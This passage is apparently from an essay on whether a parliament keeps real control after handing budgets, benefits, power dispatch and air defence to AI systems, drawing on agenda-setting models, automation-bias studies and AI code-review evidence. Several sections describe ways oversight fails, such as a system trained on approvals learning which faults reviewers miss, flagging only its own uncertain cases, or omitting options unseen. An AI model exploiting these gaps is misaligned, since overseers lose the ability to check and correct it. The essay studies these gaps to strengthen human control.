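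On this test, Parliament's yearly vote on the budget could be enough to keep the AI system from controlling public spending, provided that members can in practice reject the budget. A law that let Parliament intervene in benefit decisions only after a national scandal would only appear to protect claimants, since the decisions that matter to them happen every day.

But a right isn't protective just because it is rarely used. Some companies exist only to collect payments on loans, which involves no real choices until a borrower defaults. Under the standard, whoever decides what to do about defaults has power over such a company, even if nobody has defaulted yet. The grid may be similar. Once people have set the aim, dispatch in normal hours leaves little to decide, and the important decision may be which districts lose power in a shortage. People with a real veto over that decision might keep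 most of the control worth having, even if they used the veto only once in ten years.

IFRS 10 also treats a decision-maker as an agent if one party has a substantive right to remove it without giving a reason, and counts the agent's decisions as that party's own. Under this rule, Parliament would control everything the four systems do, as long as its right to revoke the handovers is substantive.

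The precedent is less useful for identifying who has control when Parliament doesn't, because it's possible that no one does. Under the standard, power comes from rights, so an AI system, which has none, couldn't hold it. A company also doesn't gain power over another just because the other depends on it economically.

### What happens after a refusal

A bad alternative discourages people from refusing, and a proposer can exploit it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* with a model of local referendums. A group of officials, the *agenda setter*, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. If they reject the proposal, spending goes to a level the law has fixed in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. Romer and Rosenthal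 (1979) call this level the *reversion point* in a follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*.

In a version with one human, her ideal is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she dislikes moves in either direction equally. The proposer wants 100. If the reversion point is 40, refusing would leave her 10 points from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 60, and the proposer asks for 60. If it is 10, refusing would leave her 40 points away, so she accepts anything up to 90, and the proposer asks for 90. She has the same veto in both cases and uses it sensibly, but in the second she ends up four times as far from her ideal.

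For any reversion point r below 50, the proposer gets 100 − r. At 50 or above, she would refuse any increase, so the proposer can do no better than r. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the general result with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one.

In the 1978 model, the setter can't affect the reversion point. But a handover can unintentionally worsen it, because it often depends on what people could do for themselves. Suppose the scale measures spending on roads, and Parliament's only alternative to the system's draft is a budget the finance ministry writes in a hurry. That budget gets worse as experienced officials retire.

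| Years since the budget handover | How good the ministry's own budget would be, as a point on the scale | Spending the system can get approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 12 | 10 | 90 |

Parliament votes freely every time, and the system stays within its mandate. Being able to take a function back is useful to Parliament even if it never intends to do so. For example, Parliament can get better terms when it accepts someone else's budget if it has an official who can still write one.

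The system in this example could aim for 100 without being disloyal. Its mandate might be to maximise long-term growth, or its supplier might have trained it to favour investment. If it aimed for 50, it would propose 50 however few officials were left, but that result would come from the system's aims and not from Parliament's veto.

The proposer's advantage also depends on having no rivals. If two systems both aimed for 100 and Parliament could choose between their drafts, each could win by proposing slightly less than the other, until one of them proposed 50. This competition would fail if both drafts came from the same underlying model. A right to amend the draft would also help, but only if members knew which lines to change.

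Expiry dates, which Jefferson wanted for every law, can weaken control. In the 1970s Congress considered bills that would have made it review federal programmes every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might strengthen the agencies, because a Congress unwilling to let a programme's funding fall to zero would accept an expensive proposal. They thought Congress would control important spending better if a programme kept some funding when its proposal was rejected.

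Congress usually has a fallback when it hasn't passed an agency's budget. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, describe a formula that it has followed very regularly for over a century. If the budget isn't ready when the financial year begins, the agency gets money at last year's rate, or at a lower rate if one has already passed. They interpret the formula as protecting ordinary members from extortion by the committee that drafts the bills.

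The invented state could copy this. If rejecting a draft renewed last year's budget, the first approved budget of 60 would become the next year's reversion point, and Parliament would have no reason to accept more than 60. The rule would stop the drift in the table even if the state kept no officials. It would work less well as prices rose and the old budget suited the country less. It has no equivalent for the grid, where yesterday's dispatch plan may not match today's demand.

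### Choosing what reaches the vote

Agenda control, or power over which options people can choose from, can work without any bad alternative. Suppose Parliament has three equal groups and must choose between plans A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Parliament votes on two plans, then votes between the winner and the remaining one. If each group votes for the plan it prefers, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

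Suppose three groups vote on plans A, B and C two at a time, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining plan. By two groups to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the first vote is between A and B, C wins in the end. If it is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between A and C, B wins. The plan that enters last always wins, so a system that only scheduled the votes could choose the outcome, as long as members voted for the plan they preferred each time. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision, though nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

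An AI system that prepares options could also leave some out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about his model of human agency, Benjamin Boudreaux says such omissions would be practically invisible, since people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. A veto gives no protection against this, because people can refuse only the options they are shown. For a real veto, they therefore also need some idea of what else was possible. Parliament could get this information by having another body, with its own staff, add options to the list.

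### What people do with a right to refuse

Some evidence on whether people use a right to refuse comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is not AI in the current sense, but its software classifies incoming objects and can launch missiles automatically. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the aircraft had not answered the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

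That crew had the authority not to fire, but they had very little time and wrong information, and holding fire seemed likely to get them killed. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By later accounts, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order to make ready was enough for it to launch, which left no later step at which somebody could have refused.

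A US Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, so slowing the system down is not an obvious remedy. Where a decision takes seconds, people may in practice be able to refuse only in advance, when they decide where, when and in which mode a battery may fire. DiNapoli similarly complains that the idea of a "loop" draws attention away from people's earlier decisions.

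*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, always accurate instruments contradicted it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a test at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object.

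The people with the faulty aid had accurate instruments and could disagree without penalty, so by the four conditions they had a real veto and didn't use it. That conclusion may seem too generous to the definition, because saying that people could have refused means little if they reliably fail to. One test is whether ordinary measures help, such as telling reviewers that some recommendations are wrong and paying them a bonus for each one they catch. If reviewers then begin to catch the errors, they were able to refuse all along, but if they do no better, they had no real veto, whatever the rules said.

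Ben Green's review of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), concludes that the vast majority of evidence suggests people can't provide the protection policymakers expect. It also argues that the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. An organisation may therefore have a reason to keep reviewers whose veto isn't real. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such reviewers "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

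Green's review predates AI agents, which ask for approval much more often than older software did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Mitchell and colleagues say that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper collects other people's research, and part of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts. It also applies Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases in which they most need to step in.

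People approve some things more carefully than others, though. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched agents depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention if people judge risk accurately.

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask people less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with three arrangements for an assistant that takes 18 actions over a simulated day. People either allow or deny every action, decide only when the assistant is unsure, or write standing rules beforehand. The benefits office could not review each of its 12,000 daily decisions. If it reviewed only the cases the system flagged as uncertain, the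 system would determine which of its own decisions anyone could refuse, which is a form of agenda control. Standing rules avoid that, but they can't cover a case that nobody thought of.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

A defender of the handovers could reply that a veto may work best when nobody has to use it, because others expect a refusal, as with George III and the India bill.

Kiewiet and McCubbins found evidence of this in the budgets of 43 American federal programmes and agencies from 1948 to 1979. If a president successfully vetoes a spending bill, the agency gets the usual stopgap funding, which is typically less than Congress had offered. The threat of a veto should therefore help a president who wants to spend less than Congress, but not one who wants to spend more. When the president wanted less, a 10% higher request was associated with a final budget about 10% higher, compared with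 only about 5% when he wanted more. Presidents vetoed just 18 of these spending bills, and none because it provided too little, so much of the veto's effect must have come from Congress anticipating it. That requests still had some effect when presidents wanted more suggests that they also had other sources of influence, such as public opinion.

The *override rate* is the share of proposals that people reject or change. A low rate doesn't show whether their veto works. In the example with an ideal of 50, the human never refuses a proposal, so her override rate is zero whether she gets 60 or 90.

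Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations over time, along with how long they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling override rate is a reason to look more closely, but the rate would also fall if the system were improving. Suppose the benefits reviewers override 0.2% of decisions, or 24 a day. The veto may be deterring bad decisions, the system may decide as the reviewers would even without the veto, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. Three kinds of test can help distinguish these explanations.

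| | Errors planted among the decisions | Reviewers decide a sample without seeing the system's answer | Decisions in a sample that the system expects nobody to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The veto deters | Reviewers catch most | They rarely disagree with the system | Get worse |
| The system agrees with reviewers anyway | Reviewers catch most | They rarely disagree with the system | Stay the same |
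| Reviewers rubber-stamp | Reviewers miss most | They may disagree far more often than they override | Stay the same |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and suggest checking whether reviewers take longer over complicated cases and ask for more information when the stakes rise. A blind sample gives a figure to compare with the override rate. If the reviewers would have decided differently in 6% of cases but override only 0.2%, they are letting through 29 of every 30 decisions they would have rejected. If they miss the planted errors but agree with the system in the blind sample, the decisions are good for now, but nobody would stop them if they became bad.

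Only the unreviewed sample can distinguish deterrence from agreement. Deterrence works on a minister because he can foresee defeat and drop the bill. An AI system adjusts to a veto only if it can predict refusals and has a reason to avoid them, or if refusals affect its training or its supplier's income. If neither is true, a low override rate can't be a sign of deterrence.

Training on approvals would give refusals a way to deter the system, but it might instead teach the system how to win approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system trained on tired reviewers' approvals could learn to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. It might also learn which faults reviewers miss. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the agenda setter knew how much voters would accept, and a system could learn much the same thing from thousands of approvals and refusals. To detect deterrence,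 investigators therefore need to compare the decisions themselves, because the system may have changed only how it presents them.

The tests can also distort what they measure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure people are judged by tends to stop being a good measure. If an office required its reviewers to override 2% of decisions, they would probably meet the target, but some of the decisions they overrode would be good ones picked at random.

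## Whether people understand what is being decided

A member of Parliament may still not understand a draft budget after six months to study it, even with access to every table behind it and no ties to the supplier. How much control she loses depends on which parts of the decision she doesn't understand.

### Four things people may not know

Suppose the invented state's benefits system also sorts new claims into a queue, and a claim lapses if nobody reaches it within 90 days.

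| What people might know | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| That a decision is being made | Officials think sorting is clerical, but a claim at the bottom of the queue is in effect refused |
| What the decision will do | A man whose epilepsy comes and goes will lose his rent payments in March |
| Why the system made it | The software treats a long gap between hospital visits as a sign of recovery |
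| What Parliament handed over | "Processing claims" turned out to include settling who counts as unable to work |

The engineers who built the queue might know exactly why it ranks one claim below another without knowing that low-ranked claims lapse. The man with epilepsy knows what the decision did to him and perhaps nothing else. Research on "explainable AI" mainly studies why a system produced a particular output, so it could succeed completely and officials could still think that the queue decides nothing.

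Understanding a system's decisions is different from knowing what power Parliament gave it. Someone could understand every decision the system has made so far without knowing what else it may now decide.

### How medicine defines enough understanding

Hardly anyone understands any of these things completely, so a useful criterion needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Medicine has such a standard, because doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and most patients know little medicine.

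Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her baby had a 9–10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because she thought the chance of serious injury was very small and believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby got stuck and suffered severe, permanent injuries. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any *material* risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

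This standard is workable because it requires only the facts that matter to the choice. Montgomery needed to know the fact that would have changed her decision, but not why diabetes makes babies larger. In the invented state, members would understand a budget well enough if they knew everything in it that would probably change their votes.

The standard often fails in practice, and people's sense of being well informed is poor evidence that they are. Steven Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed 207 American patients who had joined cancer trials. About 90% were satisfied with how doctors had obtained their consent, but 70% didn't recognise that the treatment was unproven. Jane Weeks and colleagues (2012) asked 1,193 patients with advanced cancer about their chemotherapy, which could prolong their lives but was not at all likely to cure them. Answers from 69% of those with lung cancer and 81%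 of those with bowel cancer showed that they hadn't understood how unlikely a cure was. Patients who thought their doctor communicated very well were more likely to be mistaken.

A signature is also poor evidence of understanding. The judges in Montgomery's case warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or by routinely demanding that she sign a form. A parliament could make the same mistake by publishing 6,000 pages of budget tables and recording a vote.

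The comparison with medical consent is weakest for handovers themselves. A patient who consents to an operation agrees only to that operation, while a vote to hand over a function is more like agreeing in advance to whatever treatment the hospital chooses over the next ten years. A patient who agreed to that would need to know what range of treatments the hospital could choose from.

### Approving a description

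The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an act under a particular description, so they can consent to it under one description but not another, even if both are true. The same applies to votes. Members who vote for a budget they don't understand are approving a description of it, so whoever writes the description influences what they approve.

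Suppose that last year the invented state spent $60 billion on hospitals and $40 billion on home care, and that the system's new draft gives hospitals $66 billion and home care $37 billion. An accurate summary could say "health spending rises by 3%" or "home care spending falls by 7.5%". If most members would pass the draft after reading the first summary and reject it after reading the second, whoever chooses the summary decides the outcome.

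Even experts are influenced by which true description of a choice they read. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many people survived each treatment, and others read how many died, which is the same information. Radiation avoids the risk of dying in surgery, and 18% of those who read survival rates chose it, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. The wording affected the doctors about as much as the others.

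This influence differs from agenda control because the members see the only draft there is. It also isn't unique to AI, since few legislators anywhere read a whole budget and civil servants have always written summaries. The influence depends mainly on whether members can get a description from somebody else. If Parliament's own staff can write a rival summary, members will ask about whatever the official one left out, and its author will have less influence.

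Members could also fail to understand the budget in the other three ways. A growth forecast looks like a fact, but it determines how much there is to spend. If the economy is worth $1 trillion and taxes take 40% of it, forecasting growth of 2% instead of 1.5% adds $2 billion to expected revenue. Members vote on the spending, and perhaps nobody notices that the forecast was also a decision. They may also not know why the draft favours hospitals, possibly because hospital waiting times are easy to measure and loneliness among the housebound is not. And when they voted in the eighth year to let a system "draft" the budget, they may not have realised that a draft nobody can rewrite sets the country's priorities.

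### What software companies have learned

Software companies have handed much of their coding to AI systems and keep detailed records, so they offer some of the best evidence on whether people still understand work they have delegated. A developer normally submits each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise reflects trends that affected everyone, and the paper's preferred estimate of AI's own effect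 is an increase of about 46%.

The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. Over the study, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company's target measured none of these changes.

Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, so the product did not visibly suffer. That is evidence for the view that understanding is dispensable, though He and colleagues note that reversals are a crude measure that can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. Review is also only a proxy for understanding, since someone who approves without comment may have read every line, and the developer who told the AI what to write may fully understand the result.

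Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace, but this gap disappears if the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't account for all of the difference.

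A more extreme case is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, supervising up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at once. The finished change added just over a million lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night.

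Sumner relied instead on three things. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. Two further copies of Claude searched each piece of new code for faults. When he found a mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it rather than correcting the code by hand. Before accepting the result, he confirmed that the tests had really run. He knows of 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but work differently. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He published his account only two months after the change, so more faults may appear.

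Sumner clearly controlled the rewrite. He understood what it was for and could have abandoned it at any time. He can't have known why most of the new lines of code were written as they were, but he had written the original program himself and could check almost everything the new one did against it. Engineers who dispatch electricity can do something similar by comparing the software's plans with known limits on each power line, but a budget has no such answers to check against.

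*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for notes, schedules and payroll. She couldn't have read the code however much time she had. One agent wrote it and others reviewed it. She kept the decisions about which changes went live and which lessons the agents carried into later sessions. She tried out new pages herself, but she couldn't see whether a backup would work, so she relied on automated checks for that.

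Several of those checks misled her. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, leaving out the missing ones. Another monitor flagged normal long-running work as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the practice.

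She responded by breaking things on purpose to see whether the tests would detect it. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she didn't need to reconstruct every choice in the code, but she did need to know what each check had observed, what its result could prove and what would happen because of it. This is one case, and the account comes from the woman who built the system, though the researchers compared it with six months of records. Still, it suggests that delegating the checks doesn't remove the need for understanding, since she had to understand less about the code but more about the checks.

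### Cognitive surrender

The woman in that study distrusted her tests, but many people adopt an AI system's answers with hardly any scrutiny, which *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls *cognitive surrender*. The paper distinguishes this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and still does the reasoning.

In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the chatbot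 was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

Surrender can still be a sensible policy. Going by those two figures, the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 38% of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Real systems do far better than that on many tasks. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) acknowledges that deferring can be rational where the AI is more accurate. Paying people for correct answers and telling them at once whether they were right made them much more willing to overrule the chatbot, but it didn't remove the harm from wrong advice.

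The experiments used short, low-stakes puzzles, so they don't show how members of Parliament would treat a budget, but they do suggest how people could miss that a decision has been made. Nave describes a person who adopts the system's decision as her own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". An official in that position would sincerely report that she had decided the claim. A column in The Straits Times argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. That seems plausible here, because officials who know they aren't making the decisions have a reason to ask who is making them.

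According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argue in a 2026 *Science* editorial that people's declining understanding of AI is a greater risk than AI becoming more powerful. They point to AI systems that design other AI systems, groups of AI systems whose communication may drift away from human language, and systems that infer people's fears and insecurities from their behaviour online. The editorial is an argument and not new evidence, but the last of these trends would make it easier to write a description that a particular reader will approve.

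### Controlling experts without following them

The main objection to the criterion is that people have always controlled experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Patients choose surgeons without knowing anatomy, and shareholders dismiss chief executives without understanding the business. They judge the results, compare what different advisers tell them, and replace those who do badly. If control required following the reasoning, no government would ever have controlled its nuclear engineers, and people would have lost control long before AI.

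In 1925 Winston Churchill, who was Britain's finance minister but not an economist, had to decide whether to return the pound to the gold standard at its pre-war value. He sent officials and the governor of the Bank of England a paper setting out the case against returning and asked them to answer it. In March he gave a dinner at which critics of the policy, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, argued with its supporters. He then took the official advice and returned to gold. Keynes wrote that summer that Churchill had been "gravely misled by his experts" and that the pound was overvalued by about 10%. British exporters struggled, and in 1931 another government left the gold standard.

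Churchill couldn't have checked the Treasury's reasoning himself and may well have been wrong, but it would be odd to say he hadn't controlled the decision. He knew he was making it, he knew roughly what each side expected it to do, and he could see that able people disagreed. A later government could see the results and reverse the decision.

AI systems may be easier to control through testing than human experts. An official can have a system decide 10,000 old claims overnight, or ask it the same question in ten different ways. Few human advisers would accept that much testing, so if governments have managed with them, they ought to manage better with AI systems.

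The objection is right that control doesn't require people to know why an expert recommends something, but its methods work only if people can judge the results and their advisers don't all get their opinions from the same source. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, examines these methods. A track record helps outsiders because some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone, as an eclipse forecast can on the day. Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their guru says, their agreement adds no evidence.

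| Function | Can people judge the results? | Are independent advisers likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity dispatch | Yes, within seconds for blackouts and within months for costs | Yes, if rival suppliers use different models |
| Benefit claims | Yes for a single claim, if someone looks | Yes, doctors and charities see the same claimants |
| Air defence | Rarely, since there may be no attack for decades | Few, and much of the evidence is secret |
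| National budget | Late, and mixed up with everything else that happened | Only if outside economists don't rely on the same system |

The traditional methods work well for the grid and could work for benefits, but they are weak for air defence and the budget. Human experts had the same difficulty, and Churchill's decision took years to judge. The handovers may make this difficulty worse by leaving fewer independent advisers.

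Suppose Parliament puts a yes-or-no question about the budget to three advisers, each of whom is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a thousand questions, so a unanimous answer is very reliable. Now suppose half of each adviser's errors come from a fault that all three share, perhaps because they consult the same AI model. They will be wrong together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often, and Parliament can't tell from a unanimous answer alone whether the advisers share a fault.

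Shared faults seem more likely with AI than with people. Steven Shaw points out in the Wharton article that a human expert knows one field, whereas AI offers expertise in every field at any time. A minister might once have asked an economist about the budget, a journalist about the economist and a lawyer about both. If all three now ask the same model, she is in effect consulting one adviser. The woman who built the healthcare platform dealt with this partly by putting hard questions separately to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without showing any model another's answer. But her everyday reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the agent whose work they checked, and Ferris and Bonilla note that they may have shared its blind spots. Different companies' models might also learn similar mistakes from similar training data, so it is hard to know in advance how much using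 several suppliers helps.

### A criterion or a support for the veto

To see whether understanding matters in its own right, suppose two parliaments use the same budget system. Members of the first understand every draft, while members of the second understand none and rely on an honest auditor, who shows them a red light for exactly the drafts the first parliament would reject. They reject a draft whenever the light is red, so both parliaments refuse the same budgets. Members can therefore have a working veto without understanding what they refuse.

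Understanding isn't enough for control either. A retired dispatcher may know the grid very well and have no say in running it. In most functions, then, understanding supports other powers and isn't a separate criterion. To have a real veto over a decision, people need to know that it is being made and roughly what it will do. To judge whether to take authority back, they need to know what they handed over. They often don't need to know why a decision was made, unless its results will come too late to judge it by, because then the reasons are nearly all they have to go on.

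The parliament with the light also depends entirely on its auditor. If a careless auditor took over, members could not tell from the colours. To avoid this dependence, they would need to know how the auditor reaches a verdict and how to catch a bad one, just as the woman with the healthcare platform needed to know about her checks.

The budget is a partial exception, because weighing hospitals against roads is also how members form their aims. If they only watched the light, they would stop weighing these choices, and after some years they might have no views for it to match. For functions like this, understanding is part of exercising control, and a parliament without it has lost some control even if it rejects all the right drafts.

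Under English law, a person can sign a lasting power of attorney, which lets someone else make decisions for them, but can revoke it only while they still have the mental capacity to do so. They can therefore lose the power to revoke it without any change to the document. Parliament's revocation statute sets no such condition, but members who don't know what the four systems decide would have little basis for choosing when to use it.

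## Whether people are still in control if the systems do what they want

A member of Parliament who can't follow the four systems might not mind. If the lights stay on, the payments reach the people she wants paid and no missile gets through, she could say she has all the control worth having. On this view, people control a function if it goes the way they want, whether or not they could take it back, refuse its output or explain it.

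Ordinary usage partly supports the view that people are still in control if the systems do what they want. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the temperature of the room, although she never touches the boiler. If she worked the boiler by hand and the room stayed cold, she would have less control. But getting the result people want can't be enough for control, because they want the sun to rise every day and it does, though nobody controls it.

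### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors, defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not "a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a range of such states. Travelling faster than light isn't plausibly attainable, and nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. A foregone conclusion is something that would happen even if nobody did anything, such as the sunrise, which is the paper's example.

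Read literally, the last condition puts the electricity supply outside Parliament's control, because the power would stay on even if Parliament did nothing for a year, making the supply a foregone conclusion. By the same reading, a householder with a good thermostat would not control the temperature of a room. Chin and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach it, so that what the thermostat does counts as the householder's doing. The dispatch software might likewise be Parliament's system, or it might have become something that happens to suit people without being under their control, like the sun. Since control includes setting goals, the natural test is whether the software would pursue a different aim if Parliament chose one. If it would not, Parliament is getting the supply it wants only by luck.

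Authorisation isn't part of the definition, so a sanctioned handover can end in a loss of control. The definition also makes control relative to a person and a level of decision. A delivery company decides which parcels go where but not how its drivers steer. Parliament could lose control of individual benefit decisions while keeping control of who is entitled.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four requirements for control, including that people can set goals and reset them when circumstances change. It distinguishes between being unable to set any goals, as when a government can't convene, being unable to set them in one area, and being unable to change goals already set. The invented Parliament still meets, so it can still set some goals. It can rewrite the entitlement rules for benefits in an afternoon, but members who haven't weighed hospitals against roads for ten years may not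 know what to put in a new budget mandate.

People also need a working *control loop*, a repeating cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it and acting. The benefits system has such a loop for each claim. Parliament needs another for the system as a whole, but its loop doesn't sense the 3,000 wrong refusals a year because its statistics come from the system itself. The paper's comparison is a bus company that decides which routes to cut using data from its timetable app, which many elderly passengers don't use.

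The third requirement is *requisite variety*, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to deal with whatever happens. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may lack the variety for a blizzard. Handing air defence to software gives the state more variety against a salvo of missiles, which no human crew could handle, but less against a fault in the software if the officers who could run the batteries by hand have left. So the handover could increase control in one respect and reduce it in another. The paper also distinguishes what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A Parliament that could switch off the dispatch software but won't risk it before an election has the first kind of variety but not the second.

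Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole and with one another. Suppose the budget system cuts outpatient clinics, so people with long-term illnesses see doctors less often. The benefits system, which treats long gaps between hospital visits as a sign of recovery, then refuses more claims. Spending on benefits falls, so does the budget system's forecast of need, and next year's draft budget moves the money to roads. Both systems have kept to their mandates, and the two ministries that check them would find nothing wrong.

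If all the suppositions about the invented state held, the benefits handover would fail on sensing and alignment, the grid handover on variety, and the budget handover on goal-setting. Air defence might pass until the software broke. These separate results are more useful than a single yes or no, because each failure needs a different repair.

However, the definition can miss a loss of control when people's goals change. In the paper's formal version, an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that can reliably achieve them. A Parliament whose members had learned to want only what the budget system was about to propose would meet this definition. Chin and colleagues partly recognise the problem, since they count replacing good goals with worse ones as a failure and mention recommendation software that radicalises its users. But by "worse" they mean goals that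 are unattainable or that threaten higher-level goals. If the higher-level goals have drifted as well, no control has been lost under this definition.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners who debate autonomous weapons often say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over them, but many have complained that nobody has defined the phrase exactly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

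The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in other circumstances as well as its current ones. For example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without mistakes, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

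This is a serious problem for the view that control lies in results. The benefits system could have been right about nearly every claimant so far while tracking hospital visits instead of illness. No one could tell the difference from its record until the clinics closed.

Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The queue in the benefits office could fail in the same way if its engineers knew how crudely it ranked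 claims but the officials who answered for it didn't. By the fortieth year, there may be no engineers left who know this. It wouldn't be enough that the system once had a careful designer, since the condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

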